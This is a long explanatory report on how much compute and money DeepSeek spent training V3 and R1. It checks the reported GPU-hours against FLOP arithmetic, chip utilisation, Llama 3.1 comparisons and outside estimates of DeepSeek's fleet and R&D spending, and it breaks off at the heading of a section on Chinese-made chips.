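Active parameters are the ones the model uses for each token. When the model predicts a token, each active parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about 4 more. V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

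6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Anyone who downloads V3 can check the number of active parameters. Epoch AI did part of this calculation from the model's configuration file. V3 has 58 layers that each contain 256 small networks called "experts", which together hold about 653 billion parameters. The model routes each token through 8 of the 256 experts in each of these layers, so a token uses one thirty-second of those parameters, or about 20 billion. Adding the about 18 billion parameters outside these experts gives roughly the 37 billion that DeepSeek reported.

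The rule leaves out most of the computation in attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the tokens before it. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later DeepSeek paper on hardware, puts the full training compute for V3 at 250 billion operations per token, while the rule gives 222 billion. With attention included, pre-training took about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, so the rule's estimate is about 11% too low.

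The context extension stage allows another check. It consisted of 2,000 training steps of about 63 million tokens each, or 126 billion tokens in all, which is less than 1% of the pre-training text. It used 4.5% as many GPU-hours as pre-training, or about five times as many per token. Attention takes more arithmetic per token as texts get longer. If the attention part of Zhao and colleagues' figure grows in proportion to length, the average token in this stage needed about three times as many operations as in pre-training. The rest of the difference is probably because the chips did fewer operations per second, since DeepSeek kept attention in a more precise and slower number format than most of its other arithmetic.

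### How hard did the chips have to work?

If DeepSeek had reported too few GPU-hours, the implied speed of each chip would be implausibly high. DeepSeek reported 2.664 million GPU-hours for pre-training, or 9.6 billion GPU-seconds. Dividing 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by that number gives about 343 trillion operations per second for each chip, or 385 trillion with attention included.

To turn this speed into utilisation, an analyst must divide it by the chip's peak speed, which depends on the version of the chip and the precision of the arithmetic. Nvidia sold the H800 both as a plug-in card (PCIe) and as a faster module (SXM). The chip handles 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as the more precise 16-bit numbers, and V3's training used 8-bit numbers for most of the arithmetic. Epoch AI assumed PCIe cards with an 8-bit peak of 1,500 trillion operations per second and got a utilisation of about 23%. Zhao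 and colleagues later wrote that DeepSeek used the SXM version, and their figures imply a 16-bit peak of about 989 trillion operations per second.

| Chip and number format | Peak speed, trillion FLOP per second | Utilisation by the simple rule | Utilisation with attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe, 8-bit (Epoch AI's assumption) | 1,500 | 23% | 26% |
| SXM, 8-bit | 1,978 | 17% | 19% |
| SXM, 16-bit | 989 | 35% | 39% |

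DeepSeek's own utilization figure is 38.9%, because Zhao and colleagues measured against the 16-bit peak. The 8-bit row for the SXM chip is a better guide to how fully DeepSeek used the hardware, and it shows that less than half of the chips' capacity went to useful arithmetic. A result near or above 100% would have been evidence that DeepSeek had understated its hours, but every version of the calculation gives a figure far below that.

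Epoch AI thought the real puzzle was why V3's training had been so expensive, and attributed it to communication between chips. The eight experts that process a token are mostly on different chips, so the system has to send each token's data to all of them in each of the 58 layers. If all this traffic had used the slower network between machines, sending the data to the experts once per token in each layer would have taken more than 11 of the run's 54 days. Training also requires sending the results back and then repeating the traffic while adjusting the parameters, so communication alone could have taken longer than the whole run.

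DeepSeek avoided this by keeping more of the traffic inside each machine and by sending data while the chips were calculating. But managing the traffic took up 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800, and Nvidia had cut the H800's link to neighbouring chips in the same machine from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second to satisfy the export rule.

### Do the dates fit?

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips. The first stage took 2.664 million GPU-hours, which works out to 1,301 hours per chip, or 54 days. The two later stages bring the total to 57 days. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the base model's knowledge ends in July 2024. DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December, which left enough time for a run of this length.

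The two DeepSeek papers on V3 also agree in detail. According to the technical report, each training step for most of the run used 15,360 passages of about 4,000 tokens, or 62.9 million tokens in total. Zhao and colleagues reported five months later that a step took 19.926 seconds. At that pace, the cluster completes 4,336 steps a day and processes 272.8 billion tokens, exactly the daily figure in their paper. Training on 14.8 trillion tokens would then take 54 days. Both papers come from the same company, so their agreement is evidence of careful bookkeeping rather than independent confirmation, though an invented total would have had to fit many other published numbers.

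*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (Press, 2025) estimates the training compute without relying on DeepSeek's reported hours. It uses general formulas based on a model's number of layers, the width of those layers and the amount of training text. The formulas give 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours, within about 10% of DeepSeek's total.

The match is less impressive than it looks, because two of Press's assumptions introduce errors that partly cancel. He assumed that most of the training used passages of 32,000 tokens instead of 4,000, which overstates the compute needed for attention. He also counted a multiplication and an addition together as one operation, which halves the total. With both corrected, his method gives about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, the same as DeepSeek's count with attention included. At his assumed speed of 300 trillion operations per second per GPU,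 that would take 3.4 million GPU-hours, about a quarter more than DeepSeek reported for pre-training. This is still good agreement for a method that uses so little information about the run.

Press predicted a similar number of GPU-hours but a cost of $2.9 million, about half of DeepSeek's figure, because he assumed that a chip costs $10,000 a year, or about $1.14 an hour. GPU-hours and FLOP are therefore a better basis than dollars for comparing V3 with other models.

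### V3 and Llama 3.1 405B

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is the best model to compare with V3, since Meta published its training figures and the two models were trained on about the same amount of text. The day after V3's release, Willison noted in *DeepSeek_V3.pdf* that training Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million GPU-hours, 11 times as many as V3.

| | V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 405 billion |
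| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | about 15 trillion |
| Operations per token, with attention | 250 billion | 2,448 billion |
| Training compute | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP |
| GPU-hours | 2.79 million | 30.84 million |
| Cost at $2 per GPU-hour | $5.6 million | $61.7 million |

The compute figures in the table are calculated from Zhao and colleagues' counts of operations per token. Meta's figure for Llama is slightly higher than the table's, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Willison also quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as saying that people expected a model of V3's ability to need a cluster of about 16,000 GPUs, eight times as many as DeepSeek used.

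Llama's figures also make DeepSeek's more believable. Meta used H100s, which do the arithmetic of AI training about as fast as H800s. Dividing Llama's compute by its GPU-seconds gives about 330 trillion operations per second for each chip, compared with 385 trillion for V3. DeepSeek's chips would have had to run only about a sixth faster than Meta's, and 8-bit arithmetic helped them do so. Almost all of the elevenfold difference in GPU-hours comes from V3 having fewer active parameters.

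R1 has no such counterpart. Reuters reported in September 2025, in a story carried by CTV News, that OpenAI had not given detailed cost figures for any of its models.

### Were the figures false?

Fortune (2025) quoted one sceptic of DeepSeek who put little trust in what Chinese companies say. CTV News reported that American companies and officials had questioned some of DeepSeek's statements about its costs and technology. Officials told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had access to large volumes of H100s obtained after the export controls began. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s.

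Others accepted the number but objected to how people used it. Gavin Baker, an investor at the Boston hedge fund Atreides Management, wrote on X that a $6 million price tag for R1 was wildly misleading because it left out earlier research, Fortune reported. SemiAnalysis described the $6 million as only the GPU cost of the pre-training run, a narrow part of what DeepSeek had spent. DeepSeek's own caveat supports both of them, so they were correcting the public's reading of the report rather than the report itself.

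Epoch AI attributed part of the disbelief about V3's reported compute to the model's quality. Llama 3 70B, a smaller Meta model, had taken about twice as much compute as V3 and did much worse on benchmarks, so some people concluded that V3's true compute must be higher. They were inferring compute from capability, the reverse of judging capability from chips, and they ignored algorithmic efficiency. V3's design included several improvements that Llama lacked.

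A large deception about V3's compute would have been difficult. The number of active parameters is public, so if V3 had really taken ten times the reported compute, DeepSeek would have had to understate the amount of training text. The true figure would have been 148 trillion tokens, ten times what Meta used for Llama. If DeepSeek had instead understated only the GPU-hours by a factor of ten, its chips would have run at about a tenth of the speed of Meta's. Epoch AI found nothing to suggest that DeepSeek had underreported its costs.

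If DeepSeek had secretly used H100s, this calculation would change little. The run would have taken roughly as many GPU-hours, perhaps somewhat fewer because H100s have faster links between chips. DeepSeek could also have owned many more chips, such as the 50,000 that some analysts credited it with, and used only 2,048 of them for the final run.

The arithmetic cannot rule out smaller errors. If DeepSeek had trained V3 on 18 trillion tokens instead of 14.8 trillion, the compute would be about a fifth higher and outsiders could not tell. DeepSeek also says in its technical report that no failure during the run forced it to go back to an earlier version of the model. Outsiders have to take both this claim and the number of chips on trust.

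### What R1 added

DeepSeek gave no cost for R1 when it released the model in January 2025. The figure appeared on 17 September, in the supplementary material to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, published in *Nature*.

R1's training had two main parts, both starting from V3's base model. DeepSeek first used reinforcement learning alone to produce R1-Zero, a model that reasoned well but wrote answers that were hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. It then trained R1 on more readable worked examples and with further rounds of reinforcement learning. Both parts ran on 512 H800s.

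| Stage | Chips × hours | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 512 × 198 | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Producing the worked examples | not given | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 512 × 80 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The figures add up, except for one discrepancy. DeepSeek said R1's own training took "about 4 days, or roughly 80 hours", but four full days are 96 hours, which would add about $16,000. The total also leaves out preparatory experiments that DeepSeek ran on older A100 chips with a smaller, 30-billion-parameter model.

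### Epoch AI's estimate

In January 2025, Epoch AI put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at about $1 million. It had to reconstruct the reinforcement learning from what DeepSeek had published. At each step the model receives a batch of questions and writes several answers to each. A program scores the answers, and the training process then adjusts the model towards the answers that scored above the average for their question. Epoch AI's formula multiplies these quantities:

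compute = steps × questions per step × answers per question × tokens per answer × active parameters × 8

The 8 is the number of operations per active parameter per token. Four adjust the model, as in pre-training. The other four generate the answer. This is twice the usual number because V3's attention needs about as much arithmetic as the rest of the model when answers are around 4,000 tokens long.

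Epoch AI read the number of steps and the average answer length from charts in the January paper. The paper did not give the number of questions per step or answers per question, so Epoch AI took both from an earlier DeepSeek project. This gave about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, a little under a fifth of V3's pre-training compute, which would cost about $1 million if the chips ran as efficiently as in pre-training. Epoch AI thought the second round of reinforcement learning might cost as much again, but also that the true number of questions per step might be half as large, so it kept $1 million as its total estimate. It considered the batch size the greatest uncertainty and thought its assumed value was about equally likely to be too high or too low.

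The updated R1 paper shows how far off the borrowed numbers were:

| R1-Zero | Epoch AI's assumption | DeepSeek's later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 8,000 | 10,400 |
| Questions per step | 1,024 | 32 |
| Answers per question | 64 | 16 |
| Answers in total | 524 million | 5.3 million |
| GPU-hours | about 500,000 | 101,000 |

Epoch AI assumed about 100 times too many answers, but its estimate of R1-Zero's GPU-hours was only five times too high, so a second error must have cancelled most of the first. With the correct number of answers, the formula gives about 6 × 10^21 FLOP. At pre-training efficiency, that would take about 5,000 GPU-hours and cost about $10,000. The actual cost was about twenty times that, so the chips must have done useful arithmetic at only about a twentieth of their pre-training speed.

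The estimate of a twentieth is uncertain because it relies on Epoch AI's average of 4,000 tokens per answer, and DeepSeek reported that answers became much longer late in training. Longer answers would mean that the chips did more arithmetic in the same time. But one would expect a large drop in speed when a model writes its answers one token at a time. Zhao and colleagues explain that a chip doing this spends most of its time fetching data from memory, and they call the speed of writing answers a critical bottleneck in reinforcement learning. Epoch AI had considered a fivefold drop in utilisation and thought it unrealistic.

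Epoch AI's estimate of the training time was better. Epoch calculated that generating the answers would take seven or eight days, and R1-Zero's training took just over eight. But Epoch based its calculation on the output of all 2,048 of DeepSeek's chips, while the actual run used a quarter of them.

DeepSeek had published every quantity in the formula for V3, and outside calculations came within about a quarter of the reported GPU-hours. For R1, Epoch AI had to guess both the number of answers and the efficiency of the chips. Either error alone would have put its estimate for R1-Zero off by a factor of twenty or more, but the two partly offset each other. The threefold error in the total therefore understates how wrong outsiders can be when they estimate the cost of reinforcement learning from incomplete information. The error had little effect on the combined cost of V3's pre-training and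 R1 because the reinforcement learning stage was so small. Epoch AI estimated that combined cost at $6.3 million, and DeepSeek's figure was $5.6 million.

### The $294,000 model

Some news reports in September 2025 treated $294,000 as the whole cost of R1, including Gizmodo's *We Finally Know How Much It Cost to Train China's Astonishing DeepSeek*, which also said the training took 512 chips. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a reprint of Nature's own news story, explained that this sum came on top of about $6 million for the base model. R1 depends on that base model, and the additional training accounts for only about 5% of the combined GPU-hours.

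The report that CTV News carried did not mention V3's cost either. It also gave the total training time as 80 hours on 512 chips, which leaves out R1-Zero and, at $2 per chip per hour, comes to $82,000 rather than $294,000. It compared the $294,000 with a 2023 statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that what he called "foundational model training" had cost much more than $100 million. The most comparable DeepSeek figure is V3's $5.576 million. Using that figure, OpenAI had spent at least 18 times as much as DeepSeek, but using $294,000 raises the ratio to at least 340. Even the smaller ratio is uncertain, because Altman did not explain what his figure covered and was speaking of models at least a year and a half older than V3.

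## What did DeepSeek spend beyond the final training runs?

By early 2025 DeepSeek and its parent, High-Flyer, had spent at least about $200 million on chips and data centres, and perhaps several times as much. DeepSeek's own figure of $6 million is the rental value of the 2.9 million GPU-hours in the final training runs of V3 and R1, so it doesn't conflict with estimates of that larger spending, although many people have assumed it does. The best known of these estimates, from SemiAnalysis, puts the price of all the AI servers that DeepSeek and High-Flyer could use at $1.6 billion.

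### Five kinds of cost

"The cost of a model" can mean at least five things. The most useful figures for American companies come from *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, and from Nathan Lambert's rough totals in *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* (Interconnects).

| Cost | What it covers | DeepSeek | American companies |
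|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run | chip time for the run that produces the released model | $5.6 million for V3 and $0.3 million for R1 | SemiAnalysis: tens of millions for Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| R&D compute | all chip time spent on developing models, including experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models | no published figure | Denain and Wu: $5 billion at OpenAI in 2024 |
| Owning and running the servers | the purchase price spread over the servers' life, plus electricity, cooling and repairs | SemiAnalysis: $944 million to operate them, on top of the purchase price | Interconnects: over $10 million a year for the electricity of a cluster of 10,000 or more chips |
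| Capital expenditure | the full price of servers and buildings when the company buys them | SemiAnalysis: $1.6 billion for servers | CSIS: hundreds of billions in 2025 for Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon together |
| Whole company | everything the company spends in a year, including salaries and the cost of serving users | Interconnects: about $500 million | Interconnects: close to $10 billion or more on AI models |

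Only figures in the same row of the table can be meaningfully compared. V3's final run cost between about a half and an eighteenth as much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, depending on where in the "tens of millions" Sonnet's cost fell. On Lambert's figures, DeepSeek as a whole spent about a twentieth as much as a large American competitor. Dividing the competitor's $10 billion a year by V3's $5.6 million gives a ratio of about 1,800, which is meaningless because it compares a company's annual spending with the cost of one training run.

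Newspapers also made the opposite mistake, reporting hardware spending as the cost of training. The headline of Deccan Herald's *How much did it cost to train DeepSeek?* (2025) put the cost at $1.3 billion rather than $6 million. The higher figure was an estimate of capital expenditure on servers, which DeepSeek could keep using for other models long after training V3.

### How SemiAnalysis reached $1.6 billion

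On 31 January 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H100, H800 and H20. DeepSeek shared them with High-Flyer, and the two companies used them for trading and serving users as well as research and training. The German technology site heise, in *DeepSeek*, added High-Flyer's older A100s for a total of 60,000 chips.

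| Chip | Estimated number | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | DeepSeek described this cluster in a paper |
| H800 | 10,000 | DeepSeek reported using 2,048 for V3; the rest is SemiAnalysis's estimate |
| H100 | 10,000 | SemiAnalysis's estimate; Nvidia denied that DeepSeek used H100s |
| H20 | 30,000 | SemiAnalysis's estimate, including chips on order |

DeepSeek's own publications account for about 12,000 of these chips, a fifth of the total. CSIS attributes the Hopper count to anonymous industry sources. The article itself introduces its counts with "we believe". The dollar totals come from the firm's own analysis, and any error in the chip count would make them wrong too.

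The total depends most on the H20s. SemiAnalysis wrote that DeepSeek had orders for many more of them, while CSIS and heise list 30,000 H20s as part of the existing stock. For 60,000 chips, $1.6 billion is about $27,000 per chip. If H20 servers cost about that much per chip and none had arrived by January 2025, DeepSeek and High-Flyer had spent only about $800 million. That would fit a more cautious statement in the same article, where SemiAnalysis said it was confident DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history. CNBC's headline, *DeepSeek's hardware spend could be as high as $500 million*, later presented this lower bound as an upper bound.

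The total also seems to have changed after publication. On 1 February, a day after the SemiAnalysis article appeared, a Deccan Herald story about it gave the figure as $1.3 billion. The article now gives about $1.6 billion. A revision of nearly a quarter within a short time suggests that the margin of error is at least that large.

The article doesn't say what period the $944 million in operating costs covers. It is probably several years, because the total works out at almost $16,000 per chip, while Lambert's figure for electricity implies a little over $1,000 per chip per year. If it covers four years and the servers last as long, buying and running the fleet would cost about $2.5 billion, or $1.20 per GPU-hour. At that rate, the final runs of V3 and R1 would have cost about $3.5 million, less than DeepSeek reported. The $6 million and $1.6 billion figures can both be right, because the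 two final runs used about 0.14% of the 2.1 billion GPU-hours the fleet could supply in four years.

DeepSeek did not report how much compute R1 had taken in its January 2025 paper. SemiAnalysis also argued that DeepSeek had left the number out because it would reveal that the company had more chips than people thought. But figures DeepSeek published in September showed that R1 had needed only a quarter as many chips as V3. This doesn't disprove the firm's estimate of DeepSeek's whole fleet, but it does suggest that the firm was wrong to infer a large number of chips from the omission.

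The firm also has a commercial interest in its estimate, and the public cannot check the calculation. SemiAnalysis sells subscriptions to its *Accelerator Industry Model*, which counts the AI chips that more than 60 customers have installed and comes with quarterly updates for a year. The article on DeepSeek refers readers to this product for details, and a striking free estimate is good advertising for it. But clients who invest based on these counts have good reason to leave if the counts are often wrong.

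### Fifty thousand of what?

In January 2025, the figure of 50,000 for DeepSeek's chips circulated in three different units. Interconnects cited an estimate by Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, of 50,000 "A100 equivalent" chips, and a lower one of 20,000 from ChinaTalk. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s. Patel and his colleagues then wrote of 50,000 Hopper chips and warned that this was not the same as 50,000 H100s.

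These fleets differ greatly in computing power. An H100 does the arithmetic of AI training about three times as fast as an A100, so 50,000 A100 equivalents match about 16,000 H100s. In SemiAnalysis's version, 20,000 chips have the H100's arithmetic speed and the other 30,000 are much slower H20s. heise suggested that Wang had confused the H100 with the whole Hopper generation, which seems likely.

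Later reports do not support Wang's figure of 50,000 H100s either. In June 2025, sources told Reuters that DeepSeek had H100s, but far fewer than that, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI firm DeepSeek reportedly using shell companies*. Reuters could not verify any number.

Nvidia denied even the smaller claim. In January it had described DeepSeek's computing as "fully export control compliant", as quoted in The Standard's *Nvidia says DeepSeek advances prove need for more of its chips*. Nvidia was in a good position to know, since its engineers had worked with DeepSeek. The House Select Committee on China (2026) told the commerce secretary that Nvidia's internal records covered this help and listed 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours for V3. But DeepSeek had published the same number, so Nvidia's staff may have copied it. Nvidia also had a reason to deny that its chips had reached a Chinese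 customer illegally. And a statement about the chips DeepSeek used for its models does not necessarily cover every chip it could use.

In a leaked transcript published by the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网, *梁文锋投资者交流会*, 2026), DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng tells investors in May 2026 that the company has computing power equal to about 20,000 "H" chips, presumably H100s or similar. Huxiu warned that software had transcribed the recording and might have got numbers wrong, and that DeepSeek had not confirmed the text. An institution that had invested in DeepSeek did confirm the text to reporters from the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily (李 and 温, *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, 2026).

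If Liang's number is right, Wang's was far too high, unless DeepSeek lost access to most of its chips in the meantime. SemiAnalysis's estimate is closer to Liang's number. Its 10,000 H100s and 10,000 H800s alone add up to his total, so the A100s and H20s push the estimate above it, but Liang may have left out chips that High-Flyer kept for trading.

### The cluster DeepSeek described

Four months before V3's release, DeepSeek publicly described a cluster of 10,000 A100s that its engineers had built in 2021 (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024, *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC*). The cluster has about 1,250 servers with eight chips each, and nearly 200 more servers for storage.

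Most of the paper is about saving money. Nvidia sold a standard server for the A100, the DGX, which joins eight chips with fast links. The engineers instead bought the A100 as plug-in cards, which are cheaper but exchange data more slowly. They also designed a simpler network with 122 switches, compared with the 1,320 that a DGX cluster of the same size would need.

| | DeepSeek's cluster | DGX cluster of the same size |
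|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic speed per chip | 83% | 100% |
| Price of the servers | 59% | 100% |
| Price of the network | 9% | 100% |
| Total price | 50% | 100% |

The engineers therefore got about 1.65 times as much arithmetic for their money (0.83 ÷ 0.50), but they had to write software to make up for the slow links. Training regularly requires adding up the adjustments that each chip has calculated. DeepSeek's software moved this addition to the servers' ordinary processors so the AI chips could keep calculating. The original design suited the smaller models of 2021, which needed little memory. When the company turned to large language models, it added faster links between pairs of cards.

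An outsider who counted DeepSeek's A100s correctly but priced them as standard servers could therefore overestimate what it spent on them by a factor of two. CSIS cites a *Financial Times* figure of 1.2 billion yuan for two data centres, which comes to about $18,000 per A100, including the buildings. DeepSeek probably didn't make the same saving on its H800s, because it bought the faster module version of that chip.

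An and colleagues also explain why DeepSeek preferred to own its chips. They calculated that renting computing power for about two years can cost as much as buying a whole cluster. Similarly, at the V3 report's price of $2 per GPU-hour, two years of rental costs $35,000 per chip, while Lambert puts the market price of an H100 at $30,000. An and colleagues add that researchers often need to train several models at once and that a cluster with "at least tens of thousands of GPUs" can meet their needs. DeepSeek had therefore disclosed in its papers that it owned 10,000 chips and thought a laboratory should have more.

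Liang's accounts of this period conflict. In the leaked talk, according to 腾讯科技's *4小时、118个回答，梁文锋内部交流回应一切*, he recalls that DeepSeek started without much money or many chips. But CSIS reports that he told an interviewer in 2023 that High-Flyer could offer DeepSeek computing power and "ample R&D budgets" from its first day. The 2023 statement fits the paper on the A100 cluster much better.

### What share of R&D compute goes into final runs?

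DeepSeek has not published its R&D compute, so the best guide is what other developers spend. Denain and Wu had an earlier Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI in 2024. They could add two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, because both disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

The companies did not disclose the cost of their final runs, so Denain and Wu estimated it. They listed the models each company released in a window that began and ended three months after the spending period, because developers pay for compute before they release a model. They converted each model's training compute into GPU-hours and multiplied the hours by a rental price. They assumed a utilisation of 15% to 35% for pre-training, a lower utilisation for reinforcement learning, and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. To see how much these assumptions mattered, they repeated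 the calculation 50,000 times with random values from around these ranges.

| Company | Spending period | R&D compute | Share of final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

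Final runs took less than a quarter of the money at all three companies, but the exact shares are much less certain. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a range of 6.4% to 23.5%. Z.ai's disclosure covers only computing services it bought from others, so its true share could be lower than 12.3%. Because chips sit idle more often between experiments than during a final run, the final runs' share would be higher if measured in arithmetic operations instead of dollars.

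As an illustration, if the $5.87 million for V3 and R1 was the same share of DeepSeek's R&D compute spending as final training runs were of MiniMax's, DeepSeek's total would be $26 million. It would be $48 million using Z.ai's share and $61 million using OpenAI's.

These totals are rough and quite possibly too low. Denain and Wu's shares cover all the models a company released in about a year, while the $5.87 million covers only two, and DeepSeek had also released V2 in May 2024. In addition, DeepSeek did much of its research to make the final run cheap. SemiAnalysis reported that the company's method for shrinking the data a model keeps in memory took a team several months to develop. Such work adds to R&D compute and reduces the cost of the final run, and both effects lower the final run's share of R&D compute. If DeepSeek had spent as much on R&D compute as Z.ai, the final runs for V3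 and R1 would have made up less than 3% of it.

A developer that follows others should need fewer experiments because it already knows what works, so its final training runs should take a larger share of its spending. MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question. DeepSeek would be hard to classify anyway, since it followed OpenAI into reasoning models but designed much of V3 itself.

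DeepSeek's spending can also be estimated from its chips. The 2,048 H800s that trained V3 can supply 17.9 million GPU-hours in a year, worth $36 million at $2 per GPU-hour. The final runs of V3 and R1 used 16% of those hours. If DeepSeek had 10,000 H800s, as SemiAnalysis believed, a year of their time was worth $175 million and the two runs used about 3% of it. Some of the hours went to serving users or to trading, so the compute used for R&D was worth less than the full amount. Including DeepSeek's A100s would raise the estimate.

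Lambert reached a figure of the same order by considering how laboratories usually test ideas, which is in thousands of runs on small models with 1 billion to 7 billion parameters. He guessed that these experiments took two to four times as much compute as V3's reported training, which would cost about $11 million to $22 million. By the 6 × parameters × tokens rule, training a 7-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens takes 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP, a little over 1% of V3's compute. His guess therefore equals roughly 160 to 310 runs of that size, which is plausible for a laboratory with thousands of chips. In Interconnects, Lambert also describes how his own team at the Allen Institute for AI fine-tuned about 1,000 models, only one of which would count as the final run, to find the recipe for a single release, Tülu 3.

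### The company as a whole

Lambert's estimate of $500 million a year for the whole company is mostly for chips. He noted that the V3 paper listed 139 technical authors, and thought salaries could easily exceed $10 million a year. SemiAnalysis put the staff at about 150 and reported offers of more than $1.3 million to promising candidates. Even if every employee earned $1.3 million, salaries would total only about $200 million. Lambert estimated that compute cost at least hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but he relied partly on Patel's count of DeepSeek's chips, so his estimate does not independently confirm SemiAnalysis's.

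The evidence is better for 2026, when DeepSeek's costs were probably not much above $1 billion a year. In 虎嗅网's summary of the leaked talk, Liang says that revenue of $1 billion a year would cover all of the company's expenses, including research. DeepSeek's revenue had reached that annual rate by the time it was completing its first outside funding round, according to The Information's *DeepSeek's Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising*.

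DeepSeek closed that funding round in June 2026 (Li, 2026, *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise*). Until then, High-Flyer had funded the company. DeepSeek had no outside shareholders and no share listing like those of MiniMax and Z.ai, so analysts in January 2025 had no financial accounts to check a count of its chips against.

### Was the $6 million misleading?

In Interconnects, Lambert called it "deceptive" to base a model's cost on the market price of the chips in its final run, because V3 could not have existed without a large number of chips for experiments. Andrej Karpathy wrote more generally, in a post quoted in *DeepSeek has called into question Big AI's trillion-dollar assumption* (2025), that compute limits the whole "innovation/experimentation engine" behind a model as well as the final run.

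Others replied that DeepSeek had stated this limit in its own report. After a reader pointed this out, Lambert added a note saying his complaint was mainly about the public's reaction. CSIS quoted his criticism with approval but said DeepSeek was not the one deceiving anybody. CNBC also mentioned the "clear caveat" within days of R1's success.

The final run is also the fairest basis for comparing two models. Lambert himself called it a very useful measure of how efficiently a model learns. Outsiders can check it against a model's size and training data, and companies define it roughly the same way. R&D compute, by contrast, depends on how many other projects a laboratory is running. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* used the final run this way and stated that its estimates left out experiments, staff and administration.

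Even so, a developer can make a final run look cheaper by doing part of the work in another model. The $5.6 million for V3, for example, excludes the cost of building the early version of R1 that supplied some of its training data. Any laboratory that trains one model on another's answers has the same problem, so a fair comparison would have to either include or exclude the cost of the teacher model on both sides.

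The cost of the final run is closer to what a competitor would spend to copy a model than to what its developer spent to invent it. Denain and Wu point out that if most of the money goes into finding out what works, a company that learns this from others can reach the same result for a fraction of the original cost. DeepSeek published its design in detail but kept its training data and much of its code private. Lambert expected it to take a few years before others could train a model as good as V3 for about $5.5 million. Until then, he expected, they would have to pay engineers to solve many of the same problems again.

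## How well can outsiders count the chips Chinese developers use?

Outsiders can count the AI chips sold legally to China to within about 25%. Their estimates are far less accurate for smuggled chips and for chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which by 2026 probably supplied about half of the computing power available to Chinese developers. This uncertainty greatly affects estimates of China's total compute but matters much less for V3, because DeepSeek said it trained V3 on a chip that China had bought legally in large numbers.

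The fullest public count is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from April 2026. It converts every chip into H100-equivalents by dividing the chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's, so an A100 counts as about a third of an H100.

| Channel | H100-equivalents | Range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
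| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 16% |
| Remote access | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | |

### Legal purchases

Analysts can estimate legal sales from China's share of Nvidia's revenue and chip prices. Epoch AI, whose data ChinaTalk uses, estimates that the A800 and H800 made up about a fifth of Nvidia's AI chip sales through late 2023, because China accounted for 19% of data centre sales in that period. It estimates the H20's later share at about 13%.

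| Chip | When China could buy it legally | Number | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 to 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| A800 | late 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| H800 | late 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | February 2024 to April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |

The A100 figure is the least certain, because Nvidia sold that chip all over the world and made the other three only for China.

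Miscounting the A800s and H800s sold to China could have misled forecasters. Within a year, these chips gave China about 155,000 H100-equivalents, two and a half times as much computing power as all its A100s. But an analyst who had overlooked them could have corrected the mistake from Nvidia's accounts by the end of 2023, a year before V3. The 2,048 H800s that trained V3 were less than 2% of those China had bought. A correct count would have shown that a Chinese company could easily assemble such a cluster, but not that the cluster could produce a model as good as GPT-4o.

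The count also depends on the unit. H20s make up three-quarters of the chips in the legal total but only about half of its arithmetic capacity. ChinaTalk notes that the H20 is arguably better than the H100 at running trained models, so a count in H100-equivalents understates what H20s can do for a company with many users.

### Chips from Chinese companies

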